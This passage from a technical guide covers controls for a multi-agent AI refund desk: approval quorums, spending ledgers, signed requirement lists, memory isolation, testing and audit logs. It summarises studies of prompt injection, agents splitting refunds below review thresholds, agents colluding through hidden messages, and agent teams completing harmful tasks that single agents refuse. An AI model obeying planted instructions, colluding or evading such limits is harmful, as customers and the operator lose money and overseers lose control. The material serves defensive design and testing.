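| Credentials | One stolen key produces both approvals | An agent uses its own key to approve whatever the coordinator asks for |
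| Information | One false message misleads both approvers | A thief falsifies both sources |
| Model | A weakness of one model affects both approvers | Both models share the weakness |
| A person outside the team takes part | The agents complete the approval among themselves | The person relies on the agents' summary |

The quorum checks already require approvers to have separate credentials. Giving approvers separate information probably helps more than using separate models, since the models in Kodathala's test improved so much when they had the facts. The person outside the team needs those facts too.

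The list of approvers also has to come from the retailer's staff records, so that invented identities like those in AISI's test can't count as approvers.

### Carelessness and pressure

A person may take less care when a colleague is also checking. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* lists this diffusion of responsibility among the criticisms of double-checking, and Schrock warns that it can make a larger quorum worse.

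The formulas can be used to calculate how much carelessness a second approver can offset. Suppose one manager working alone would miss 11% of bad refunds. If two managers make unrelated errors, each could miss up to 33% before the pair did worse than that one manager. If their errors are correlated with *ρ* = 0.5, each could miss only up to about 19%.

Schrock recommends tracking how long approvers take and how often they refuse, and giving less weight to an approval signed moments after the approver opened the request. This can expose careless approvals, but only afterwards, unless the payment service also enforces a minimum review time.

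Both managers should judge the whole refund. If Amir checked only the bank account and Beth only the returned machines, each would feel responsible for something, but only Amir could catch a wrong account. The desk would be back to one reviewer for each kind of fraud.

A thief may threaten or bribe managers instead of deceiving them. Getting a refund through takes two coerced managers, so the managers should come from different departments, and none should report to another. Choosing the two approvers at random also helps. If a thief has coerced two of the three managers, there is a two-in-three chance that the honest one will be chosen and can end the request by refusing.

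Dishonest approval software could also show Amir and Beth different explanations of the same refund. Both signatures would still be valid, so Schrock recommends that the payment service flag any differences in what the managers signed.

### Absences and emergencies

*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists the lack of a second nurse, interruptions and heavy workloads among the main obstacles to double-checking. The refund desk's third manager solves the first problem only if the managers are away at different times. If all three attend the same Monday meeting, the third adds no cover during it. The retailer should stagger their holidays, register any substitute's key in advance, and never let an agent choose the substitute.

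If too few managers are available, the refund should wait. Schrock's draft defines no emergency override, and the retailer has already ruled out letting one person approve refunds in an emergency. Even if only one refund in ten went to a single manager, the share of bad refunds that passed would rise from 1.2% to 2.2%, assuming *p* = 11% and unrelated errors. The share could be much higher in practice, because a thief would call every fraudulent refund urgent so that only one manager reviewed it.

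Some organisations can't wait for several approvals, for example if a delay would put someone in danger. They could let one person authorise a short list of actions under a strict limit, with an immediate alert to the other approvers and a review the next day. Reserving this override for actions that stop something is safer still. Any one of the retailer's managers should be able to halt all refunds, but restarting them should take two.

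### A quorum for the refund team

For refunds above $5,000, the retailer should require two of three managers, with these conditions:

1. The managers are Amir, Beth and Carl, who work in different departments and have no part in proposing the refund.
2. A model from a different developer than the agents' model checks the request first. It can block the refund, but its approval doesn't count.
3. The gate picks two managers at random and sends each the same facts from the retailer's own records. Neither learns the other's decision before making their own.
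4. The third manager gets a notice and can object before the payment. The gate asks for the third manager's approval only if one of the first two hasn't answered within half an hour, which leaves time to finish within the one-hour window.
5. One refusal ends the request, and nobody can override the quorum.

This arrangement needs only two full reviews for most refunds, and one absence doesn't stop a legitimate refund.

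The retailer still shouldn't count on passing only 1.2% of bad refunds. If its managers performed like Hossain's volunteers (*p* = 24.2%) and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, two of them would both approve 15.0% of bad refunds. Adding a model that missed 11% of bad refunds would reduce this to 7.2%, if its errors had the same correlation with the managers' joint errors.

Giving the managers better evidence and training would probably help more than choosing managers who think differently. Without the model, halving each manager's miss rate would cut the 15.0% to 6.8%, while halving the correlation would cut it only to 10.4%.

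## Harm made of actions that each pass the rules

A single refund of $5,700 would need approval from two of the retailer's three managers. But the payments agent can issue thirty refunds of $190, which add up to the same amount, without human review because each is below $200. The gate applies its rule correctly, but the rule covers only one refund at a time, so it doesn't prevent the combined loss.

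### Limits on totals

The retailer can apply the same thresholds to a running total. Suppose the gate adds up all refunds to a card or account in the past 30 days, including the proposed one. The first $190 refund passes. The second brings the total to $380 and goes to a reviewer, and the 27th brings it to $5,130 and goes to the managers. An honest customer who returns two expensive items in a month will also wait for a reviewer.

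A limit on the total refunded to each payee misses refunds that go to thirty different cards, so the desk also needs a limit on its own daily total. Suppose the desk normally pays $12,000 a day in refunds that nobody reviews, and the retailer sets the limit at $15,000. On an ordinary day, the desk could then pay 15 extra refunds of $190 before the next one went to a reviewer.

This limit has to apply to the desk as a whole, not to each agent separately. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) points out that two agents permitted one purchase each will make two purchases. Similarly, three payments agents with a $15,000 limit each could pay out $45,000 in total.

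Telling the agents about a shared limit doesn't make them keep to it. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gave a planner, an executor and a verifier a joint budget of 20 command runs. The team exceeded it in all five trials, using 57 to 72 runs. When the agents could see a live count, the median fell from 70 to 29, but four of five trials still went over. When software refused the 21st run, every trial stopped at 20, and the team made about as much progress on the task.

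Limiting the executor to 14 runs and the verifier to six also prevented every overrun. Fixed limits need no shared counter, but one agent can run out while another still has runs left.

An earlier version of the software guard made no difference because it counted something other than the commands. The refund desk could make the same mistake if its agents can also issue gift cards but it counts only card refunds.

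### Counters that stay correct when agents act at once

Suppose a customer has received nothing this month, and two payments agents each check a $190 refund to the same card at the same moment. Each agent reads a total of $0, finds that $190 is within the limit, and pays. The total is now $380, and no reviewer was involved.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, describe a ledger that prevents this with three operations:

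1. **Reserve.** Before a payment of *a*, the ledger checks that

   paid + reserved + *a* ≤ limit

   for every total the payment affects, here the payee's and the desk's. If it fits them all, the ledger adds *a* to the reserved amounts. As with single-use approvals, the check and the update form one indivisible step, so the second agent's check has to include the first agent's $190.
2. **Confirm.** When the bank reports the payment, the ledger moves *a* from reserved to paid. Repeating the confirmation changes nothing.
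3. **Cancel.** If the payment didn't happen, the ledger releases the reservation.

When the outcome of an operation is unclear, *Agent libOS* (2026) charges the full reserved amount unless it has a better measurement. The refund desk can do the same until staff have asked the bank.

If a coordinator can pass part of its allowance to another agent, the ledger has to subtract that part from the coordinator's own allowance. *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, does this, but an early version let a coordinator increase its allowance by transferring a negative amount.

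FORGE's rule language can also compute sums. Palumbo and colleagues use it to block further code edits once more than 1,000 changed lines are waiting for a security scan. But the sum covers only the history of the action under review, so it would miss thirty refunds in thirty separate cases, which don't appear in each other's histories. FORGE also has no built-in support for time, so a daily limit needs manual bookkeeping. A ledger at the payment service is a simpler way to limit total refunds.

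Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested their ledger in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company would tolerate up to $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. When a price alert gave every agent a reason to buy at once, checks on individual orders approved every one, and the losses averaged 2.4 times the tolerance. With 1,000 agents, the losses reached 48 times the tolerance. The ledger kept losses within the tolerance at every team size, provided that it priced each order's risk correctly. A control that halted purchases only after losses had reached the limit overshot it by 3% with instant information and by 120% with delayed information.

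The ledger let through all the routine orders before the alert but only 14% of those the alert triggered. Later orders had to wait until the budget renewed. At the refund desk, a thief who uses up the daily limit in the morning leaves honest customers waiting for a reviewer in the afternoon.

Budget renewal is also a weakness. In a simulated campaign spread over three budget periods, 72% of the attempted value got through because the budget reset each period. A rolling 30-day total doesn't reset this way, which is a reason to prefer it for payees.

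### Requirements that change on the way

A ledger can protect a limit that applies to every case, but other requirements apply to only one task, and agents learn of them from the coordinator's messages. In MasDrift, most of the lost restrictions disappeared at the first handoff. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a digital signature can protect such requirements in transit.

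The coordinator is the only agent that reads the user's request. It writes a handoff, which a relay delivers to two subagents and a merger. Each subagent proposes values for its own part, and the merger combines them into a decision. Some versions then check the decision. If the check finds a violation, the merger gets one chance to correct the decision, and if that fails, the system does nothing.

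The 48 invented tasks concern IT access, finance approvals and new suppliers. Each has two mandatory requirements, mixed in with preferences, background and a withdrawn draft rule. One of the two involves both subagents' parts, so neither subagent can satisfy it alone. Chen and colleagues ran every task under five conditions:

- No attack.
- A relay shortens the handoff to at most 120 words.
- The relay rewrites or removes a requirement.
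- A tool result tells one subagent that the user has revised the requirement.
- A tool result tells the merger that the requirement is only advice.

They compared several kinds of handoff. The simplest were free text and a structured list in JSON, a common data format. In a third kind, a language model checked the decision against the structured list.

The most elaborate kind of list pairs each requirement with an exact quotation from the request and a test that software can run. At the refund desk, an item might pair "refund no more than $60" with the test *refund* ≤ 60. Ordinary code drops any item whose quotation isn't in the request, and later runs the tests on the merger's decision. In the signed version, code also signs the list with a key that no model receives.

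The table gives the share of runs in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, carried out a decision that broke a requirement:

| Condition | Free text | Structured list | Structured list, model check | Testable list, unsigned | Testable list, signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 62.5% | 56.2% | 18.8% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Shortened handoff | 75.0% | 56.2% | 16.7% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
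| Requirement altered | 91.7% | 91.7% | 52.1% | 79.2% | 0% |
| False revision to a subagent | 75.0% | 64.6% | 16.7% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| False advice to the merger | 60.4% | 52.1% | 18.8% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Signing made a difference only when the relay altered a requirement. Without a signature, the code checked the decision against the forged requirement. Signing let the code reject every forgery, as the design guarantees, but the system then completed none of the altered tasks. An attacker who can change messages can therefore still stop the work.

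In the other conditions, the improvement came from running the tests. Code caught 78.7% of 61 faulty decisions, while a language model with the same information caught 59.0% and raised more false alarms. The tests mostly stopped bad decisions without producing better ones. When there was no attack, the system completed 43.8% of tasks correctly, whether it used the structured list or the signed one.

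### Errors made before signing

The remaining violations came from how the coordinator read the request. Its lists captured 85.1% of the requirements, and 54 of the 139 items it kept were preferences it had marked as mandatory. When Chen and colleagues supplied a perfect list, the violations disappeared in every condition.

They then attacked this step directly by adding one line to the request before the coordinator read it. The line withdrew a requirement, changed it or asked the coordinator to omit it. They repeated the main comparisons with two more models:

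| Runs that broke a requirement | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack, structured list | 56.2% | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| No attack, signed list | 14.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Altered on the way, unsigned list | 79.2% | 50.0% | 91.7% |
| Altered on the way, signed list | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Line added before signing, signed list | 37.5% | 63.9% | 97.2% |

In every violation in the last row, the list was already wrong when the code signed it. The signature protected whatever the signer had accepted, just as the managers' valid signatures protected a false claim.

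The first two rows also suggest that signed lists add little for a model that rarely breaks requirements on its own. Both newer models did slightly worse with the lists when nobody attacked, because the code enforced incorrectly extracted items. With gpt-oss-20b, the coordinator also failed to produce a usable list in 8 of 36 tasks. The study tested no flagship models, which may extract requirements more reliably.

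Checks before signing can help. Chen and colleagues wrote checks that, among other things, look for obligations in the request that the list doesn't cover. In a replay of the recorded runs, the checks blocked every violation caused by the added line. They also refused 45.8% of harmless requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b. Many of those runs would have failed or broken a requirement anyway, so the share of correctly completed tasks fell by at most 8.3 percentage points. These results are a best case, because the checks' word lists drew on the same attack lines they had to catch.

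The refund desk can avoid most of the problem by having ordinary code take the order number, the maximum sum and the original card from the order database and sign them. The coordinator then doesn't have to extract requirements from a stranger's email. When an employee describes an unusual job in prose, the employee should confirm the list of requirements before the code signs it.

### Text and memory outside the gate

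A gate on tool calls doesn't cover text that an agent shows directly to a user. In the AgentDojo tests, 10 to 12 of 4,745 attacks still succeeded when FORGE was used and the agent was repeatedly reminded of the user's request. All of them were in one travel task, in which planted text gets the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its final answer. The agent calls no tool to make that recommendation, so FORGE had nothing to block.

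The refund desk's replies go through an email tool, so the gate checks them. If the retailer adds a chat window to its website, it should send each answer through the same check before the customer can read it.

Memory is harder to control because information can stay there for days. OpenClaw, a framework for personal assistants, normally lets one agent serve several people. Each person has a separate conversation, but the agent adds facts and daily logs from a shared memory to every exchange. When Alex's manager asks about a meeting, the agent can therefore reveal something Alex said in private about a medical appointment.

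Palumbo and colleagues replaced this agent with four, each with its own files and search index:

| Agent | Whom it serves | Which agent it may ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | Alex | Projects |
| Manager | Alex's manager | Personal |
| Projects | The project team | Personal |
| Client | An outside client | Projects |

This permits four of the twelve possible directions. FORGE checks each question before it reaches the other agent and each answer before it returns. Both checks are necessary, because permitted questions can form a chain. The client's agent may ask the projects agent, which may ask the personal agent, so a rule about who may ask whom doesn't alone keep Alex's private details from the client.

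The answering agent doesn't learn who asked, which makes it harder for a compromised agent to exploit a relationship. No agent stores the exchange in memory, so an answer given to the manager can't appear later in a conversation with the client.

In the earlier example, where the manager asked about Alex's week, a language model checked the answer. A second scenario didn't need a model's judgement. A client asked for results from an unreleased product, and FORGE would release them only if the event graph contained a vice-president's approval, so rewording the answer couldn't satisfy the rule.

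The case study shows how the controls work but doesn't measure how often the privacy check fails. Its rules were also written by hand for these four agents. At the refund desk, the agents' memory should last only as long as a case. If they need to keep something longer, writing it to shared memory should count as an action, and reading it should restore the labels it had when it was written.

### How the team's structure changes the risk

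Some companies rely on models to refuse harmful requests as well as on a gate. A model that refuses a whole task may carry out one innocent-looking part of it. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, measured this by giving harmful requests to single agents and to teams in 13 arrangements. The tasks involved using a browser, writing code and operating a desktop computer. Only the agents' roles, connections and memory changed. These are the shares of harmful tasks that GPT-4o, an older model, completed:

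| Arrangement | Browser | Code | Desktop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Coordinator and one executor | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Coordinator and two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Coordinator and four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Network of four equals | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

In the browser tests, the team with two specialists completed 3.8 times as many harmful tasks as the single agent. It also completed slightly more ordinary tasks (95.2% compared with 92.9%), so a company that measured only useful work would have chosen it. Hagag and colleagues think the specialists had too little context to recognise the harm. In the network of equal agents, every agent could see the goal, and more of them refused than in the team with specialists.

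No arrangement was safest in every test. Of the three ways of connecting four agents, a coordinator with four specialists was the riskiest in the browser tests but the safest in the other two sets of tests. Sharing memory didn't reliably improve safety. Of six combinations of structure and task, one became safer as the agents could see more, two became riskier, and three showed no clear effect. *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (2026) concludes that the same architecture can raise or lower risk, depending on the models, roles and communication rules.

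Stronger models were much less sensitive to structure. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the harmful coding tasks in any arrangement. But even strong models did somewhat worse on desktop tasks when a coordinator delegated the work.

The study covers malicious users, not planted instructions or compromised agents, and none of its teams had a gate. It therefore doesn't predict how many wrongful refunds would get through. It does show that a model's refusals when it works alone are poor evidence of how a team built from the same model will behave. The refund table doesn't depend on refusals, because a $6,000 refund needs approval from two managers however many agents divided up the work.

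### Agents that misbehave together

Several agents can do the same harmful thing at the same time without planning it together. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined AgentDojo runs in which agents with different tasks had encountered the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of the agents then took the same kind of external action, such as making a payment or sending a message. If many agents read one poisoned document, they could therefore appear to be conspiring.

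There is less evidence of deliberate coordination. Hagag and colleagues cite experiments in which agents colluded through hidden messages, sometimes without being told to, because their rewards were badly chosen. They also cite attacks that spread from one compromised agent to others. In AISI's test, later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, which is a kind of cooperation but does not show that they shared a plan. None of this shows how often agents collude in ordinary business use.

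Rules on single actions would be weak against collusion between agents. Heng proves that a checker can judge every proposal correctly only if it can distinguish any two situations that need different verdicts. An honest $190 refund and one that several agents have arranged can have the same amount, card and order history. A rule that uses only those facts must allow both or refuse both. Checking the agents' messages may help, but agents can coordinate without saying so in a form that a rule can recognise.

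Limits on the result work better because they don't depend on detecting a plan. In another of Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulations, colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into small payments. The shared ledger let $459,000 through, and a cap on each agent's share reduced this to $200,000, even with 40 colluders. The protection failed when the agents could label nonrefundable payments as refundable, so the ledger has to get such information from the payment service.

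Even with the refund desk's daily limit, colluding agents could still take about $3,000 on an ordinary day. Requiring a warehouse scan before small refunds as well would prevent most of that loss, since the agents can't produce a returned kettle. But customers would then have to send back cracked kettles that the retailer might prefer to write off.

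## Testing the controls and keeping the record

The retailer should try to break the refund desk before any customer depends on it. The tests need a complete copy of the desk with invented customers, a dummy payment service and no open internet connection, so that a failed control can't harm anyone. They start with legitimate work to measure how many false denials the gate causes.

| Test | What to record | Stop deployment if |
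| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Legitimate tasks | Finished, refused and escalated cases, and the final state of orders and payments | The gate wrongly refuses more than 1% of actions |
| 2. Forbidden actions | The verdict, the rule behind it, and any change to the database or payments | Any forbidden action runs |
| 3. Injected instructions | Actions requested, actions executed, and text sent to customers | A forbidden action runs, or a reply contains someone else's data |
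| 4. Altered and reused approvals | What each approval covered, and how many payments followed | Money moves on a forged, altered or used approval |
| 5. Missing approvers | Whom the software asked, when, and what they answered | A refund above $5,000 goes out with fewer than two approvals, or one absence blocks an honest refund |
| 6. Failed gate | Actions attempted and executed during the failure | Any action runs without a recorded decision |
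| 7. Several agents at once | Running totals, payments per approval, log entries per action | A total passes its limit unreviewed, an approval pays twice, or an entry is missing |

The 1% in the first row is a business choice. In the other rows, a single failure is enough, because software that fails once will probably fail again in the same circumstances.

### Running the tests

When testing forbidden actions, the retailer should send the requests from a script, because real agents might decline to make them and leave the gate untested. In *KedgeFlow* (2026), a program plays a compromised agent and always makes the harmful request. The injection tests do need the real agents, and they need several runs of each case because a model may resist an instruction once and follow it the next time.

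The twelve tests in *KedgeFlow* are also a good source of attacks for testing approvals. They include a forged approval inside a tool's result, details changed after a genuine approval, an approval meant for another recipient, and two simultaneous uses of one approval. The tests count each stage separately, from the policy's decision to the final dispatch, so a tester can tell where an attack stopped.

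A lost reply is harder to test. Suppose the bank pays Jana but the connection drops before it confirms, and the payments agent tries again. *Permission to Retry* (2026) studies such failures with an invented refund that is allowed to take effect only once. A checker that shares no code with the controls counts the payments and checks whether the system truthfully reported the job as done. The retailer's checker should likewise read the dummy payment service's own records.

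To check how the system handles missing approvers, the tester should try four cases: one manager doesn't respond, two managers don't respond, one manager refuses after a colleague has approved, and an approval arrives just after the one-hour deadline.

A gate can fail without crashing. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, broke a gate and the services it relied on in 13 ways, including freezes, cut connections and a full disk. A slow database was almost as disruptive as a crashed one. With 50 milliseconds of delay added in each direction, the gate decided 12% of the requests sent during the fault, compared with 8% when the database crashed. In a further test of three of the faults with real tool calls, no call by an agent set to fail closed ran without a recorded permission.

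Tests can stop working too. One of Jing's simulated faults stopped taking effect after a code change, and the measured fail-closed rate fell from 87.5% to 81.2% even though the gate was no worse. The retailer should run each test once against a deliberately broken control to confirm that the test catches the failure.

### Counting requests and executions separately

Counting both the forbidden actions that agents request and those that are executed separates the agents' behavior from the controls' performance. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, two models often requested actions that the gate then refused, which a count of executions alone would have hidden. If the agents request nothing forbidden, a count of zero forbidden executions is little evidence that the gate works.

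For one AgentDojo attack, which tries to get an outsider into a company's Slack workspace, the benchmark's usual scoring counts an attempt as a success even if the gate blocks it. Palumbo and colleagues found 33 such runs under FORGE's provenance rules, in which the gate had refused all 110 of the attacker's calls. Counting only attacks that took effect reduced the number of successful attacks from 43 to 10 out of 4,745, or from 0.9% to 0.2%. Those ten were the hotel recommendations described earlier.

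### What the controls cost in useful work

The AgentDojo test used GPT-4o, an older model, as the agent. Palumbo and colleagues ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks five times under each set of controls. Every row below includes the benchmark's built-in defence, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Controls added | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success, usual scoring | Attacks that took effect |
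| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| A model picks the permitted tools for each task | 73.4% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, provenance rules | 62.5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| FORGE, stricter information-flow rules | 33.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The provenance rules trace each argument of a call, while the stricter ones label the agent's whole context. The difference between 0.9% and 0.6% is within the variation between runs, so the stricter rules bring no measurable gain in security, and the agent completes 29 fewer tasks in every 100 under them.

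Whether the provenance rules are worth using depends on how common attacks are. If one case in 100 contains an attack, then over 10,000 cases the rules would prevent about 13 successful attacks and leave about 2,100 more tasks unfinished. They would be worthwhile only if a successful attack cost the company at least as much as about 160 unfinished tasks. That is plausible for a leaked customer database, but not for a wrongful $60 refund.

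Enforcement instead raised success rates on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. Palumbo and colleagues found that with FORGE, the average success rate across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks.

The difference comes mainly from what counts as completing a task. An ordinary AgentDojo task requires the agent to do what the user asked, so a security rule that blocks a necessary step makes it fail. The airline tasks also require the agent to follow the airline's rules, and the benchmark checks the final state of the database. Cancelling a ticket against those rules fails the task, so blocking the cancellation gives the agent another chance to succeed.

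Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) examined this in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using the same airline tasks and a small model, GPT-4o mini. The airline's cancellation tool accepts any properly formed request, even if the policy forbids it. Without a gate, 78% of failures left the database wrong with no error message, so neither the agent nor an observer had a reason to correct them. The paper's gates read the booking before each change, refuse the change if it is forbidden, and return the reason so that the agent can look for a permitted solution.

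With four such gates, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same increase. Most of the gain came from tasks in which a gate blocked something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on the other tasks could have been due to chance. FORGE's airline results follow the same pattern, with success rising from 38.6% to 69.7% where it had blocked at least one action and staying at 84.8% elsewhere.

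This also suggests why the retail gain was so small. Reddy and colleagues point out that the retail tools already reject many forbidden requests, and their own retail gates brought no improvement. The retailer should likewise build rules into the tools themselves where it can.

The check of individual gates is worth copying. The cancellation gate blocked 161 actions, all correctly. The baggage gate blocked 42 actions, only two of which were wrong, so it mostly obstructed good work even though the overall result improved. Agents also don't always recover after a refusal. In one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five times.

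Some of the benefit of checks may come from giving the agent a second attempt. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tested a placebo that sent every proposed change back once without checking it. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the share of airline tasks solved in all three runs rose from 26% to 28% with the placebo and to 40% with real checks. With gpt-oss-120b, the placebo worked as well as the checks. The system in that study lets an action through once the agent has used up its revisions, so unlike a gate, it helps an agent follow the rules but can't enforce them.

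In this way, a rule against refunding the same order twice could keep a case at the refund desk from failing. The leak rule mostly protects other customers, so the retailer should expect the agents to finish less work with it in place.

### Reading small samples

If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

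*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Trials without a failure | The true rate could be as high as |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 300 | 1% |

These are one-sided 95% bounds. For large samples, 3/*n* is a good approximation.

In one of Palumbo and colleagues' tests, a document contained instructions to email secret merger plans to an outsider. An agent with only a warning in its prompt sent the plans in all five trials, and FORGE prevented this in all five of its trials. If FORGE had no effect, the chance that all five leaks would occur in the trials without it would be 1 in 252. Ten trials are therefore enough to give good evidence that FORGE helped, but five trials without a leak can't alone show that leaks are rare.

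FORGE blocks by construction, so the same request, facts and rules always produce the same verdict. The 45% bound therefore reflects uncertainty about everything the verdict depends on, and doesn't mean that the rule might fail to apply in 45% of cases. A fact may be wrong, an action may bypass the gate, or the rule may not cover an unusual case. Testing 300 different cases checks for these problems much more thoroughly than repeating one test 300 times, which hardly checks for them at all.

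Even then, the bound holds only for cases like those in the test. An attacker looks for a case that works rather than picking cases at random, so the retailer should choose tests for the gate that cover every rule, limit and route. Sample size matters more for the agents' behaviour and for false denials. If 300 varied, ordinary actions produce no wrong refusals, the true rate could still be 1%, which is ten wrong refusals a day at 1,000 actions a day.

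Large numbers can also mislead. Shaw's gate returned 125,112 decisions, and all of them were in the log. Treating them as independent trials would put the rate of lost entries below about 1 in 40,000. But entries are at risk mainly in the fraction of a second around a crash, and Shaw caused most types of fault only five times. The first row of the table is the better comparison for any one of those types.

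### What the record should contain

After the tests, the retailer still needs a record of what the desk does, both to investigate mistakes and to answer auditors. An entry for Jana's $340 refund might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Written by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Case and time | Case 731, 14:02:11 | Gate |
| Agent and customer | Payments agent, version 3, acting for Jana | Gate |
| Exact action | Refund $340 for order 5120 to the card ending 0922 | Gate |
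| Origin of the data | Sum from the order database, card from an email | Gate |
| Policy and verdict | Version 12, "different card" rule, held for a reviewer | Gate |
| Review | Supervisor's name, opened 14:20:05, approved 14:21:10 | Approval software |
| Result | Paid, with the bank's reference number | Payment service |

The last column matters because an agent's own account may be wrong. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) examines an invented firm's claim that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no approval on file. If the server's log is complete, that email disproves the claim. For another email, the server's log for that hour is lost, so nobody can tell whether a person approved it.

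The refund record should also list the decision and the result separately. In Shaw's tests, the log contained 287 decisions that never reached the software that requested them, and 4,548 that arrived after the software's usual two-second deadline. An "allow" entry therefore doesn't prove that the action ran.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, starting in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the system. A refund desk probably doesn't count as high-risk. Zhao notes that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, so even the companies it covers have to work that out.

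### Protecting the record and keeping it complete

A hash chain makes changes to the log visible. *aiAuthZ* (2026) gives every entry a sequence number, the hash of the entry before it, and a hash of its own:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *e*ᵢ),

where *H* is the hash function, *i* the sequence number and *e*ᵢ the content of the entry. Changing an old entry therefore breaks the chain at that point. An administrator with full access could recalculate the whole chain, so the retailer should regularly copy the latest hash to a place that this administrator can't alter.

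Customers may ask the retailer to erase their data, but nobody may change the log. *aiAuthZ* stores personal details in encrypted form and calculates the chain from a fingerprint of them. The retailer can then delete the details and keep the entry, and the chain can still be verified.

A chain protects only the entries that are saved to it. Shaw set a database to confirm entries before saving them to disk, then crashed it. Seven decisions disappeared over five runs, but every chain still passed its check because only the newest entries were missing, which left a shorter chain with no gaps. With the normal setting, which saves each entry before the gate answers, no decisions were lost in five crashes. Saving first took about 45% of the gate's time per decision. On one laptop, the gate still typically handled 58 decisions a second, far more than a desk with 1,000 actions a day needs.

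Entries can also vanish without a crash. Jing's log was complete when one program wrote to it at a time, but simultaneous writers overwrote or damaged each other's entries:

| Simultaneous writers | Entries lost before the fix |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Jing then made each writer lock the file, write the whole entry at once and wait until it was on disk. No entries were lost after that, though each write took about 4.5 times as long. The software that read the log also skipped damaged lines without warning, so the retailer should count those lines separately.

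The best way to check that the log is complete is to compare it with a record that the desk doesn't write. Each night, a program should match the payment service's refunds with the gate's log in both directions. A refund with no log entry suggests that the entry was lost or the refund bypassed the gate. If the payment service never made an approved refund, the cause may be harmless, such as a lost connection, but a customer is probably still waiting for the money.

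### Warning signs in live use

| Sign | Possible causes | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approvals within a few seconds | Reviewers no longer read the evidence | Set a minimum review time and send test requests |
| Almost no refusals by reviewers | Rubber-stamping, or a policy that escalates harmless refunds | Send test requests, then adjust the limits |
| More overrides of the classifier's blocks | A bad rule, or pressure to work faster | Read the written reasons and correct the rule |
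| A sudden rise in the gate's refusals | A software error, a new product or an attack | Compare the refused requests with the last change |
| Many refunds just below $200 | Someone is splitting a larger sum | Check the totals for each payee and for the desk |
| Payments without a log entry | Lost records or a route around the gate | Halt refunds until staff find the cause |

Approval speed is the easiest of these measures to interpret. Hossain's volunteers took a median of 33 seconds with the most helpful evidence, so a supervisor who approves a refund in three seconds has hardly read the request. A low refusal rate is harder to interpret, because most customers are honest and a good supervisor may go days without a reason to refuse.

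Test requests can help show whether reviewers catch fraud. The retailer tells its reviewers that it will occasionally send them a fraudulent refund that can't be paid, and it records how many they catch. At one test a day, a supervisor who catches every one for three working weeks scores 15 out of 15, but a supervisor who usually misses 18% would still have about a 5% chance of that score. If a supervisor approves the first three, the retailer has enough reason to act.
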